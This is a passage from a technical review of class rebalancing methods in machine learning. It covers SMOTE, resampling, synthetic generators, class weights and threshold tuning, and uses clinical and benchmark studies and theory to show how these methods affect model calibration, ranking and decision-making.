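Developers can also train a model to generate minority cases. A generative adversarial network trains one neural network to produce examples and another to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples in many small steps. Neither has to place new points on lines between old ones, but the formula for the odds in the balanced data still applies, as it does for any generator. The bracketed term in that formula equals 1 everywhere only if the synthetic distribution exactly matches the real minority distribution.

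Suppose 10% of the clinic's sick patients have a subtype of the disease that a generator trained on the sick patients never produces, and the generator gets the other 90% right. In the balanced data, patients with the features of that subtype keep their true odds of disease, since only real records represent them. Everyone else's odds rise by a factor of 110. If one patient from each group had a true risk of 50%, their predicted risks would be 50% and 99%, so the generator damages the ranking as well as the calibration.

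Xia and Klusowski bound the excess loss from a generator by its total variation distance from the true distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. In this example the distance is only 0.1, so the distance can be small even when the error for a small group is large. Under suitable conditions, the distance for diffusion models has two parts. One shrinks as the number of steps grows, while the other depends on how accurately the model has learned to remove noise and can't be fixed by adding steps. A class with 100 members gives the model little data to learn from.

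The bound also applies when a language model writes the minority examples, such as invented scam messages for a fraud filter. The language model draws on its own training text, so it could supply kinds of scam missing from the developer's data. It could also write typical scams far more often than unusual ones, and the filter would then learn too low a probability for the unusual kinds.

Sakho and colleagues tested an adversarial network and a diffusion model as generators, using random forests on six heavily imbalanced datasets. They chose these datasets because at least one rebalancing method beat doing nothing. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the minority class and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.388 without rebalancing, 0.391 with SMOTE, 0.344 with the adversarial network and 0.402 with the diffusion model. Their own method, which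 draws examples from local normal distributions, averaged 0.409. On one dataset, a run with the diffusion model took 306 seconds, compared with 7 for their method. These scores don't measure calibration, but they give little reason to expect that a more elaborate generator will reproduce a small class more faithfully.

### Estimating the bias from the majority class

To measure a generator's bias directly, a developer would need many real minority cases that the generator has not used, and these are exactly what is missing. Lyu and colleagues propose measuring it on the majority class instead. At the clinic, their method works as follows:

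1. Train the generator on the 100 sick patients and produce 9,800 synthetic ones.
2. Split the healthy patients at random into a group of 100 and a group of 9,800.
3. Train the same kind of generator on the 100 healthy patients and produce 9,800 synthetic healthy ones.
4. For a candidate model f, subtract its average loss on the synthetic healthy patients from its average loss on the 9,800 real ones. Call the result B₀(f).
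5. Add B₀(f) to the average loss on the synthetic sick patients, and choose the model that minimises the corrected total.

The third step uses only 100 healthy patients because a generator trained on all 9,900 would probably make smaller errors than the one trained on the sick patients.

Let B₁(f) be the corresponding bias for the sick, which the developer can't observe. Ignoring chance variation, the training loss differs from the loss on a truly balanced population by −0.495·B₁(f) without the correction and by 0.495·[B₀(f) − B₁(f)] with it. The correction therefore helps when the two biases are similar and does harm when they have opposite signs. Lyu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the biases are close for every model the training could choose, but it doesn't require the synthetic patients to be realistic.

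They illustrate the assumption with two normally distributed classes that mirror each other around zero, and a generator that pulls both means towards zero by the same proportion. The two biases are then identical for a logistic regression without an intercept. But almost every practical model has an intercept, and including one makes the assumption fail even in this symmetrical case. Raising the intercept increases every predicted risk, which lowers the loss on the sick and raises it on the healthy. Near an intercept of zero, B₀ and B₁ therefore change at the same rate in opposite directions. To a first approximation, the correction removes the error in the slope and doubles the error in the intercept.

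Real classes rarely have the same structure. If sick patients fall into several distinct subtypes and healthy people form one broad group, a generator may lose a sick subtype without losing anything comparable from the healthy group, and B₀ would not show this.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on heart ultrasound images from 1,246 patients whose hearts pumped very poorly and 7,766 others. They trained a neural network to turn each image into 512 features, applied SMOTE to those features and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data. The correction did not help with ordinary SMOTE. The average loss was 0.5705 without it and 0.5724 with it, a difference within chance variation. The researchers then deliberately made the synthetic data worse by pulling each class's synthetic points towards that class's centre. With this distorted data, the correction reduced the loss in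 all 20 splits at every level of distortion, and by 0.019 at the strongest level.

Because the experiment distorted both classes in the same way, it largely built in the assumption that their biases match. It shows that the correction can work when the biases match, but not that they match for generators in ordinary use. The lowest loss in the experiment, 0.5629, came from combining the correction with the most distorted data. If the correction only undid the distortion, we would not expect it to do better there than with ordinary SMOTE, so part of the gain may have another cause.

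## Measured effects in clinical and benchmark prediction models

If rebalancing only adds an offset, a model trained on balanced data should rank patients as well as one trained on the original data but overstate every patient's log-odds by the same known amount. Several groups have measured how closely real models follow this pattern.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested rebalancing in simulations under favourable conditions. They generated the patients from a logistic regression model, so the models they fitted had the right form. Their 24 scenarios combined training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, between 3 and 24 features, and event rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. For each scenario, they drew 2,000 training sets and fitted logistic regression to the original data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They tested the models on 100,000 new patients.

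The offset formula gives calibration intercepts of −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 for the three event rates. After balancing, the median intercepts were −0.7 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −4.5 or lower, while those of models trained on the original data stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. No balancing method raised the median AUROC in any scenario. Undersampling often reduced it, most of all when events were rare and there were many features. With 2,500 patients, a 1% event rate and 24 features, undersampling leaves about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge.

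The same researchers also used records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. The models predicted malignancy from age, tumour size and the number of papillary structures (small growths inside the tumour). In the training set, 518 of 2,695 women had cancer, so the formula predicts an intercept of −1.44. The observed intercepts ranged from −1.32 after SMOTE to −1.50 after undersampling, and both confidence intervals include −1.44. The AUROC was 0.79 or 0.80 whatever the researchers did to the data.

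### Beyond logistic regression

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to more flexible methods, comparing six learning algorithms. Logistic regression, support vector machines (which fit the boundary that best separates two classes), random forests and XGBoost do not rebalance the data themselves. XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other two, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample the majority class as part of their procedure. The researchers trained each algorithm on the original data and on data balanced in four ways: undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a step that deletes cases whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class. Only four of the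 30 resulting combinations involved no rebalancing.

The 18 scenarios had event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%, with 8 or 16 features and training sets 0.5, 1 or 2 times the recommended minimum size. On average, no rebalanced model was better calibrated than the models trained without any rebalancing. At an event rate of 20%, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble had median calibration intercepts of −1.27 and −1.3 even on the original data, close to the −1.39 expected from full balancing. At 2%, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.02 on the original data and between 0.15 and 0.19 on the rebalanced data.

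Random forests trained on oversampled data were an exception. At an event rate of 20% they stayed well calibrated, and at 2% their Brier score was as low as without oversampling. On real patient data, however, every rebalanced model overstated the risk, including the random forest with oversampling. In that test, Carriero and colleagues predicted death within 90 days of admission to intensive care, using 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing.

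A much larger comparison, included in the review by Intharah and colleagues, covers 1,566 models. Its researchers took patients treated for depression from four health databases and defined 58 prediction tasks, each with thousands of possible predictors. They trained penalised logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on the original data and on eight rebalanced versions, with up to 20, 10, 2 or 1 negative cases for each positive one. Rebalancing generally did not raise the AUROC, either in the training database or in the others. Models overstated risk more the closer the ratio was to 1:1, as the formula implies. For random forests, oversampling sometimes made ranking much worse, with the largest drop in AUROC around 0.3.

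### Predicted and observed intercepts

*Tipping the Balance*, by Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), reports the broadest set of intercepts. They collected ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and invited the developers of several published models to retrain their models, changing only the class proportions. Rebalancing always brought the share of positives to 50%, so the predicted intercept is −log[(1 − π)/π], where π is the original share.

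Andersen and colleagues do not specify whether they fixed the slope at 1 or let it vary when fitting the intercept, but their results suggest they let it vary. For example, their random forest for low blood sugar has an intercept of −2.73 on the original data. With the slope fixed at 1, this would mean the model overstated the odds fifteenfold, and such a model would be unlikely to achieve a lower Brier score than always predicting the base rate, as this one did. With a free slope, the intercept is the estimated true log-odds for patients to whom the model gives a 50% risk. The formula predicts the same intercept under both definitions, because a model trained on balanced data should give 50% to a patient whose risk equals the base rate.

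| Task | Share of positives | Model | Predicted | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | Logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes | 21.6% | Logistic regression | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | Logistic regression | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
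| Survival of sepsis | 92.6% | Gradient boosting | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | Neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | AutoGluon | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes | 21.6% | TabPFN | −1.29 | −1.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours | 4.6% | Gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
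| Low blood sugar in intensive care | 1.85% | Random forest | −3.97 | −3.66 | −2.68 | −2.72 |

(AutoGluon is software that trains several models and combines them. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial tables, so that it can predict the labels of a new table without further training.)

After undersampling, every intercept in the table is within 0.35 of its predicted value, across six kinds of model besides logistic regression and base rates from 2% to 93%. In the sepsis task the positive class is survival, so balancing reduces the share of positives and the intercept's sign flips. The rebalanced model therefore underestimates survival, giving a patient with a 93% chance an estimate of 50%.

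Oversampling and SMOTE match the formula for logistic regression but often fail to for flexible models. The gap is clearest in the 48-hour mortality task. Of the patients to whom the undersampled model gives a 50% risk of death, about 4% die, close to the base rate of 4.6%, compared with about 29% for the oversampled model and 41% for SMOTE. The oversampled and SMOTE models overstate risk far less than the formula predicts because a flexible model can fit copied or interpolated cases closely without raising the predicted risk of the real patients around them. Their predictions are still too extreme, and their calibration slopes of 0.66 and 0.71 are worse than the 0.87 of the model trained on the original data. TabPFN with oversampling instead underestimates risk at a 50% prediction, since about 65% of those patients have raised ketones.

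Three of the study's results are unsuitable for this comparison. Before any resampling, its model for cardiovascular death has an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas always predicting the base rate would score about 0.03. The original model therefore behaves as though it had been trained on rebalanced data. In the task of predicting weekly low blood sugar, the stated share of positives is 9.6%, but a well-calibrated model could not have the reported Brier score of 0.138 at that share. The shift of −0.9 after undersampling would fit a share of about 29%. The CatBoost model (another form of gradient boosting) for diabetes in Pima women has an intercept of +0.62 after undersampling, which matches the predicted size but is probably missing a minus sign.

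Andersen and colleagues estimate that, across all tasks, oversampling lowered the AUROC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. The change for undersampling was not statistically significant. The Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080.

Other studies found more mixed effects on calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed for studies that compared models trained with and without oversampling and found 14 that measured calibration. Nine reported that oversampling made calibration worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results. Some flexible models respond only weakly to oversampling, which could explain part of this disagreement, though the search does not show whether it does.

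### Finding more of the positives

Many developers rebalance because they see a large improvement when they do, usually in sensitivity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positives that a model flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged.

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* describes models built to predict which people with diabetes would spend at least 7, 14 or 30 days in hospital in the following year. Models trained without oversampling labelled almost everyone as a non-case, so the developers made the typical decision to judge them not useful and leave them out of further analysis. Yet these models had about the same AUROC as those trained with random oversampling, which means they ranked patients about equally well. A lower threshold would probably have made them flag about as many of the right people.

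In the ovarian cancer study, models trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers at a threshold of 0.5, with a specificity of 96%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data. This brought sensitivity and specificity into the same range as rebalancing did, with sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%.

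Researchers who propose new resampling methods often use the G-mean, √(sensitivity × specificity). At the clinic, with a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on all patients has a G-mean of 0 and the model trained on the balanced set has a G-mean of 0.85, though both rank patients identically. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would give the first model a G-mean of 0.85 too.

Intharah and colleagues measured how much of SMOTE's apparent benefit comes from this effect. Their benchmark used 106 two-class datasets and six learning methods, from single decision trees to gradient boosting, which makes 636 pairs. They compared SMOTE with no resampling:

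| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 (combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are positive) | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

SMOTE also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs. It greatly improved the measures that depend on a threshold but did not improve those that depend only on ranking.

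For random forests and gradient boosting, the survey also compared SMOTE with a threshold tuned on the training data. The tuned threshold gave a higher G-mean, by a median of about 0.04, and class weights did as well as SMOTE. The comparison somewhat favours the tuned threshold, because the researchers chose it to maximise the G-mean and left the SMOTE models at their default threshold. A SMOTE model with its own tuned threshold might have done equally well. Even so, the result gives no reason to resample when using random forests or gradient boosting.

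The case for rebalancing is stronger with a weak learner, such as a single decision tree, when the software applies a fixed threshold. Intharah and colleagues regard the gains in recall and G-mean in that setting as well supported, but their published comparison of rebalancing with a tuned threshold doesn't cover weak learners. A fully grown decision tree gives nearly every case a probability of 0 or 1, so changing the threshold alters few predictions.

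Few developers who use SMOTE check whether a simpler remedy would work. Intharah and colleagues read the full text of a random sample of 110 SMOTE applications. Half compared the result with the same model trained without resampling, nine tried class weights or a tuned threshold, and two checked calibration. In 46 of the 110, the developers resampled the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Synthetic cases in the training data can then be interpolated from real cases in the test data, which inflates every measure of performance. All eight studies that measured this effect found inflated results, so gains reported after resampling the whole dataset are weak evidence for SMOTE.

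### When rebalancing improves the ranking

A change of threshold can't raise the AUROC, so gains in ranking would be a better argument for rebalancing. In 2019, Kovács published the largest benchmark to report such gains. According to Intharah and colleagues, Kovács ran 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four learning methods: nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. Averaged over the datasets, SMOTE gave better results than no oversampling for every learner and every measure. It raised the mean AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. Kovács, who had no method of his own to promote in the comparison, concluded that oversampling is a reasonable way to improve classification.

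These gains are large enough to matter, but the benchmark did not include random forests, gradient boosting, class weights or a tuned threshold. It also reports averages, which a few datasets with large gains can raise. The 2026 survey instead counts how often SMOTE wins, and finds an even split on AUROC. It also reviews a 2022 study by Elor and Averbuch-Elor, which found that balancing helped weak learners but did not improve the predictions of strong ones.

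The simulations by Carriero and colleagues show the same dependence on the learner. These are the median AUROCs for an event rate of 2%, eight features and 1,797 training patients, of whom about 36 had the event:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
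| Oversampled | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| SMOTE | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Undersampling raised the support vector machine's AUROC by 0.13, a gain that changing the decision threshold could not have produced. The random forest also improved with every rebalancing method, while XGBoost got worse with all of them. But the best rebalanced model only matched plain logistic regression on the original data, so a developer who had also tried logistic regression would gain nothing from rebalancing.

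Carriero and colleagues searched fewer settings for the support vector machine and XGBoost than for the random forest, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap without rebalancing, though they think tuning is unlikely to change the effect of the corrections. With 16 features, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble ranked patients better than the algorithms without built-in undersampling, but were often less well calibrated. In the intensive-care data, rebalancing slightly improved how well the support vector machine ranked patients and worsened ranking for every other algorithm. The random forest trained on the original data ranked patients best.

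In Andersen and colleagues' study, rebalancing improved the AUROC in one of the 15 combinations of task and model, again a random forest with very few positives. The data were 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements from intensive care, of which 1.85% were low. Undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.19. The latter depends on how many false alarms are among the cases the model ranks highest, so undersampling seems to have improved the ranking overall but not at the top, among the cases that would trigger a hospital's alerts. The Brier score also worsened, from 0.016 to 0.118.

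Newer models seem to benefit even less from resampling. Intharah and colleagues ran TabPFN-3.5, a 2026 version of a pretrained network for tabular data, on 38 tasks with and without SMOTE. SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and its area under the precision-recall curve by 0.032, and raised its Brier score by 0.012. Without resampling, TabPFN-3.5 ranked cases better than random forests and gradient boosting, whether or not those models used SMOTE. The survey also cites a test of the earlier TabPFN-2.5 on two-class tasks, in which moving the decision threshold worked better than undersampling, oversampling or adding synthetic cases.

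Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-class problems. The survey reviews a 2026 benchmark of more than 40 methods on 57 datasets, in which resampling was more competitive when there were more than two classes.

### What miscalibration costs in decisions

An overstated risk matters when someone acts on it. Net benefit measures the consequence by counting the patients a model would have a doctor treat and subtracting a penalty for those treated needlessly. If the doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, then

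Net benefit = (TP − [t/(1 − t)] · FP) / N

where TP is the number of sick patients treated, FP the number of healthy patients treated and N the number of all patients. The penalty follows from the doctor's own threshold. At a threshold of 10%, for example, each needless treatment counts as one ninth of a useful one. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and a model with a negative value does more harm than having no model and treating no one.

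At the clinic, the two models have the same AUROC but lead to very different decisions:

| Doctor's threshold | Trained on all patients | Trained on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Treats 1,070 patients, net benefit 0.003 | Treats all 10,000, net benefit −0.042 |
| 10% | Treats nobody, net benefit 0 | Treats all 10,000, net benefit −0.10 |

The balanced model gives even patients with a negative test an 18% risk, which is above both thresholds. At the 5% threshold, a doctor who follows the balanced model therefore treats everyone, including 9,900 healthy people, while one who follows the first model treats only the patients with a positive test and does some good.

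van den Goorbergh and colleagues plotted net benefit over a range of thresholds for the ovarian cancer models, where a high predicted risk could mean referral to a specialist cancer surgeon. Rebalancing reduced it strongly, and at thresholds of 30% or more it was negative. The offset explains why. On the scale of a balanced model, a 30% risk corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, so a doctor who means to refer women with a risk above 30% would in fact refer many whose risk is a third of that.

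A doctor could avoid the loss by converting the threshold too. On the clinic's balanced model, a true risk of 10% appears as 92%, and a doctor who treated only above 92% would treat nobody, as with the first model. But the doctor would need to know how much the data was rebalanced, and the conversion works only if the error is a plain offset. The gradient boosting models for 48-hour mortality show that the error may not be a plain offset after oversampling or SMOTE.

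There is less evidence from larger datasets and from practice. Intharah and colleagues cite one other analysis of net benefit, on a national dataset of more than 1.8 million surgical patients, in which the model trained on the original proportions did best. They found no study that compared decisions made in practice with and without a SMOTE-trained model, so the size of any harm or benefit to patients is unknown.

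## Why the effect depends on the type of model

In the clinical studies, undersampling shifted nearly every kind of model by about the full offset. Oversampling did the same to logistic regression but often not to more flexible models. The fit of a logistic regression is a compromise between patients, so extra copies of some patients change it. Extra copies have little effect on a model that can fit every training patient exactly, because it already fits the patients being copied.

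### Decision trees and random forests

Suppose ten patients have blood test results from 1 to 10, and only those with results of 6 and 9 are sick. A fully grown decision tree keeps splitting the patients until each final group, or leaf, contains only sick or only healthy patients. It puts each split midway between neighbouring results from different classes, so it predicts sickness between 5.5 and 6.5 and between 8.5 and 9.5. If new patients' results are spread evenly between 0.5 and 10.5, the tree predicts sickness for 20% of them, the same share as in the training data.

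Suppose a developer oversamples by giving each sick patient four records, so that there are as many sick records as the eight healthy ones. The leaves around 6 and 9 were already pure, and each now holds four identical records. The splits don't move, so the tree still classifies 20% of new patients as sick.

A developer who undersamples keeps two of the eight healthy patients, say those at 3 and 8. The sick patient at 6 is now the nearest remaining patient to anyone between 4.5 and 7, and the sick patient at 9 is the nearest to anyone above 8.5. The tree classifies 45% of new patients as sick. The average over all 28 possible pairs of healthy patients is 53%.

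*Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation* also explains that copying data points has less effect than developers expect because a method may depend more on the distinct points than on the number of copies of each. Moving the copies slightly apart restores some of the effect, and random jitter works surprisingly well for this.

The full offset returns when leaves hold more patients. A leaf with one sick patient and four healthy ones gives a risk of 20%. With four copies of the sick patient, it gives 50%, as the formula predicts.

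Random forests lie in between, because they grow each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training records. With the original ten records, each patient is missing from about 35% of the samples. After oversampling, each sick patient is missing from only 1% and each healthy patient from 36%. The forest's average predicted risk therefore rises from about 21% to about 31%, well short of the 50% that full balancing would imply.

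This may be why the random forests of Carriero and colleagues stayed calibrated after oversampling at an event rate of 20% but overstated risks after undersampling. Their tuning probably helped too. They chose the minimum leaf size, between 1 and 10, by cross-validation on data they had already oversampled. Copies of the same patient could then be in both the fitting and the validation data, which makes small leaves look better than they are. The oversampled forests did not stay calibrated at an event rate of 2%, and Carriero and colleagues leave the explanation to further research.

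Undersampled forests don't follow the offset exactly either. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in part of Alberta, where 0.06% of the training records contained a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the fire-free records, grew forests of 500 full trees and removed the offset from the predictions. The highest predicted total of fires was still more than 40% above the lowest, although the totals should have been about equal if the offset were the only error. The predicted total rose with the share of fire-free records kept, which Phelps and colleagues trace to the trees' bias towards the *minority* class. It also rose with the number of features each split could choose from.

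The number of features considered at each split matters because trees that can choose from more features resemble each other more, so their average prediction is closer to 0 or 1. In simulated data, increasing this number from two to ten raised the highest prediction only from 0.952 to 0.984, but after the offset was removed, those two predictions became 0.37 and 0.65.

### Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly

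Large neural networks can also fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. By the offset formula, a weight of 256 should add 5.5 to the log-odds. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), that number was no longer clearly related to the weights.

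The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions gave a test image the same label, against 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

Byrd and Lipton then flipped 5% of the training labels so that the classes overlapped. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. But networks trained on fewer cat images labelled more test images as dogs, and giving the remaining cats extra weight did not restore the balance. Like the fully grown tree, the network responded to which examples were present and hardly at all to their weights.

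A theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear models motivated these experiments. Data are linearly separable if a straight boundary can put every training example on its correct side. In that case, no set of coefficients is best, because scaling up any set that separates the data makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, therefore keeps increasing the coefficients. Meanwhile, the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends only on where those examples lie.

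The offset is still present in this process. If an example has log-odds m in favour of its true class, its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. A weight w turns this into

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as lowering m by 4.6, but m keeps growing until 4.6 is negligible by comparison. In a logistic regression with one healthy patient at x = 0, one sick patient at x = 1 and log-odds of α + γx, the unweighted boundary lies at 0.5. Giving the sick patient a weight of 99 moves the best boundary for a given large γ to about 0.5 − 2.3/γ, which is 0.27 when γ is 10, 0.48 when it is 100 and 0.498 when it is 1,000.

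Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that in separable linear problems, weights change how fast the model approaches its final solution but not the solution itself. The remaining distance shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that predictions began to converge long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Xu and colleagues also show that when the data are not separable, the weights permanently shift the boundary within the part that the model cannot separate, much as they shift the intercept of an ordinary logistic regression.

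### When class weights still matter

Anything that stops the log-odds from growing keeps the weights effective. L2 regularisation does this by penalising the squared size of the coefficients. In the two-patient example, it holds γ at a finite value, so the boundary stays off-centre. Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some of their effect under L2 regularisation but not under dropout, which switches off random units during training without penalising large coefficients. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, though it was unclear why. It is therefore hard for a developer to produce a particular shift, because its size depends on a regularisation setting that has no obvious connection with class proportions.

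Stopping early has a similar result, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains what the loss weights do early in training. Its experiment trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without loss weights, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150, but it could not distinguish the rare digits from each other until step 183. With loss weights, it improved on all of them together and had made balanced progress by step 70.

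Their simplified mathematical model reproduces this order. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly the distinction appears in the labels. This number is about √R times larger for distinctions among common classes than for those among rare ones, where R is the ratio of class sizes. With R = 10, distinctions among common classes are learned about three times as fast. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency remove this difference in speed but do not change the final solution.

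Changing the form of the loss can have a lasting effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) points to the vector-scaling loss, which multiplies the log-odds inside the loss by a factor that depends on the class. The effect of this factor grows in proportion to the log-odds, whereas the effect of a weight is constant. In the two-patient example, halving the sick patient's log-odds inside the loss moves the boundary to about one third, and it stays there however large γ becomes.

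### Retraining only the final classifier

A deep network for images consists of many layers that turn an image into a list of features, its representation, and a final linear layer that classifies those features. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, asked which part suffers when some classes are rare. They used a dataset of 1,000 kinds of object with between 5 and 1,280 training images each, and tested on equal numbers of every kind:

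| Training | Overall accuracy | Classes with over 100 images | Classes with under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions throughout | 44.4% | 65.9% | 7.7% |
| Balanced sampling throughout | 45.1% | 61.8% | 15.5% |
| Natural, then whole network retrained on balanced sampling | 46.3% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Natural, then only the classifier retrained on balanced sampling | 49.5% | 61.5% | 27.0% |

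Training on the natural class proportions gave the best representations, so most of the harm was in the last layer, where common classes had larger coefficients than rare ones. Shrinking the large coefficients without retraining gave 49.4% accuracy. The learned prior in these networks was therefore mostly in the size of the coefficients. The intercepts made a negligible difference, so Kang and colleagues left them out of this calculation.

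Better accuracy didn't bring good calibration. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2021) measured the ECE of similar networks on the same dataset. ECE compares a network's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice is right. It was 13.7% after ordinary training, 9.0% after the classifier was retrained on balanced sampling, and 4.9% when only one scaling factor per class was retrained. The test set was also balanced, so the retrained classifiers had the right class prior for it, and their remaining error was overconfidence. On images in their natural proportions, that prior would have been wrong and would have counted against the retrained classifiers, so the comparison could have come out differently.

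Zhong and colleagues' remedy again works by keeping the log-odds finite. The training target for the true class is normally a probability of 1, which only infinite log-odds can reach. In one experiment with 100 classes, they lowered this target to 0.6 for the most common class and 0.9 for the rarest. Their network's ECE was 4.8%, compared with 20.2% for one that used class weights in the second stage of training.

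Stromberg and colleagues return to the retraining of the last layer with a more precise question about how large the class weights should be. The usual choice is the ratio of the class sizes, π₀/π₁, where π₁ is the share of the rare class. They show that this is too small to equalise the error rates of the two classes when the number of features d is not small compared with the number of examples n. For normally distributed classes and a squared loss, the right weight is

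π₀/π₁ + (π₀/π₁ − 1) · δ/(2π₁ − δ), with δ = d/n

For the clinic's 10,000 patients, the usual weight is 99. With 100 features, the formula gives 197, and with 200 or more, no weight can equalise the error rates. In tests on photographs of faces, smaller samples also required larger weights.

### Tabular models that learn from their context

The pretrained network TabPFN receives labelled rows as input, called the context, together with the row to predict. There is no training loss to weight, so a developer can only change the context or the threshold. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, compared the options on 11 two-class datasets, using TabPFN-2.5 with contexts of 100 to 1,000 rows, of which 5% to 30% belonged to the minority. The test sets were balanced:

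| Method | Average accuracy of the two classes | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.710 | 0.446 |
| Threshold set to the minority share | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| Undersampling | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Synthetic minority rows from a related model | 0.691 | 0.407 |
| Random oversampling | 0.621 | 0.259 |

TabPFN's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies when the context was balanced, but too low for the minority class when it was imbalanced. McDowell and colleagues call this a bias towards the majority, but a correct model would do the same. If 10% of the context is positive, probabilities that are right for that population will be too low on a test set that is half positive. TabPFN seems to take its class prior from the context, which would explain why undersampling and moving the threshold both work.

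Copying minority rows made the model favour the majority even more, the opposite of the intended effect. McDowell and colleagues attribute this to the model fitting narrow spikes around the repeated rows. Identical rows that always have the same label may also make the data look less random than they are, so that the model generalises less from each minority row. Either explanation would fit Andersen and colleagues' finding that TabPFN underestimated the risk of raised ketones when given oversampled data.

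Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, found that balanced contexts also improved ranking. They tested five such models on two sets of loan records. On the set with an 8% default rate, the mean AUROC was 0.703 with randomly chosen rows, 0.734 with balanced rows and 0.690 with SMOTE. They describe the class mix of the context as an implicit prior, but a change of prior alone can't raise the AUROC. Balancing probably helped because it gave the models far more real examples of the rare class. They fixed the size of the context, and a random context of 10,000 rows holds about 800 defaulters, while a balanced one holds about 5,000. A developer with only 800 defaulters in total can't get this benefit.

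### What this implies for language models

In their one measurement on a language model, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 model, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and varied the class weights. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and at that point the weights were still affecting its answers.

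Today's large pretraining runs use most documents only once or a few times, and the same words can continue in many ways, so no model can give every next token in the corpus a probability close to 1. Because such data are not separable, we can infer from the theory that a source's mixture weight should have a lasting effect on the model's learned priors, as class proportions do in logistic regression.

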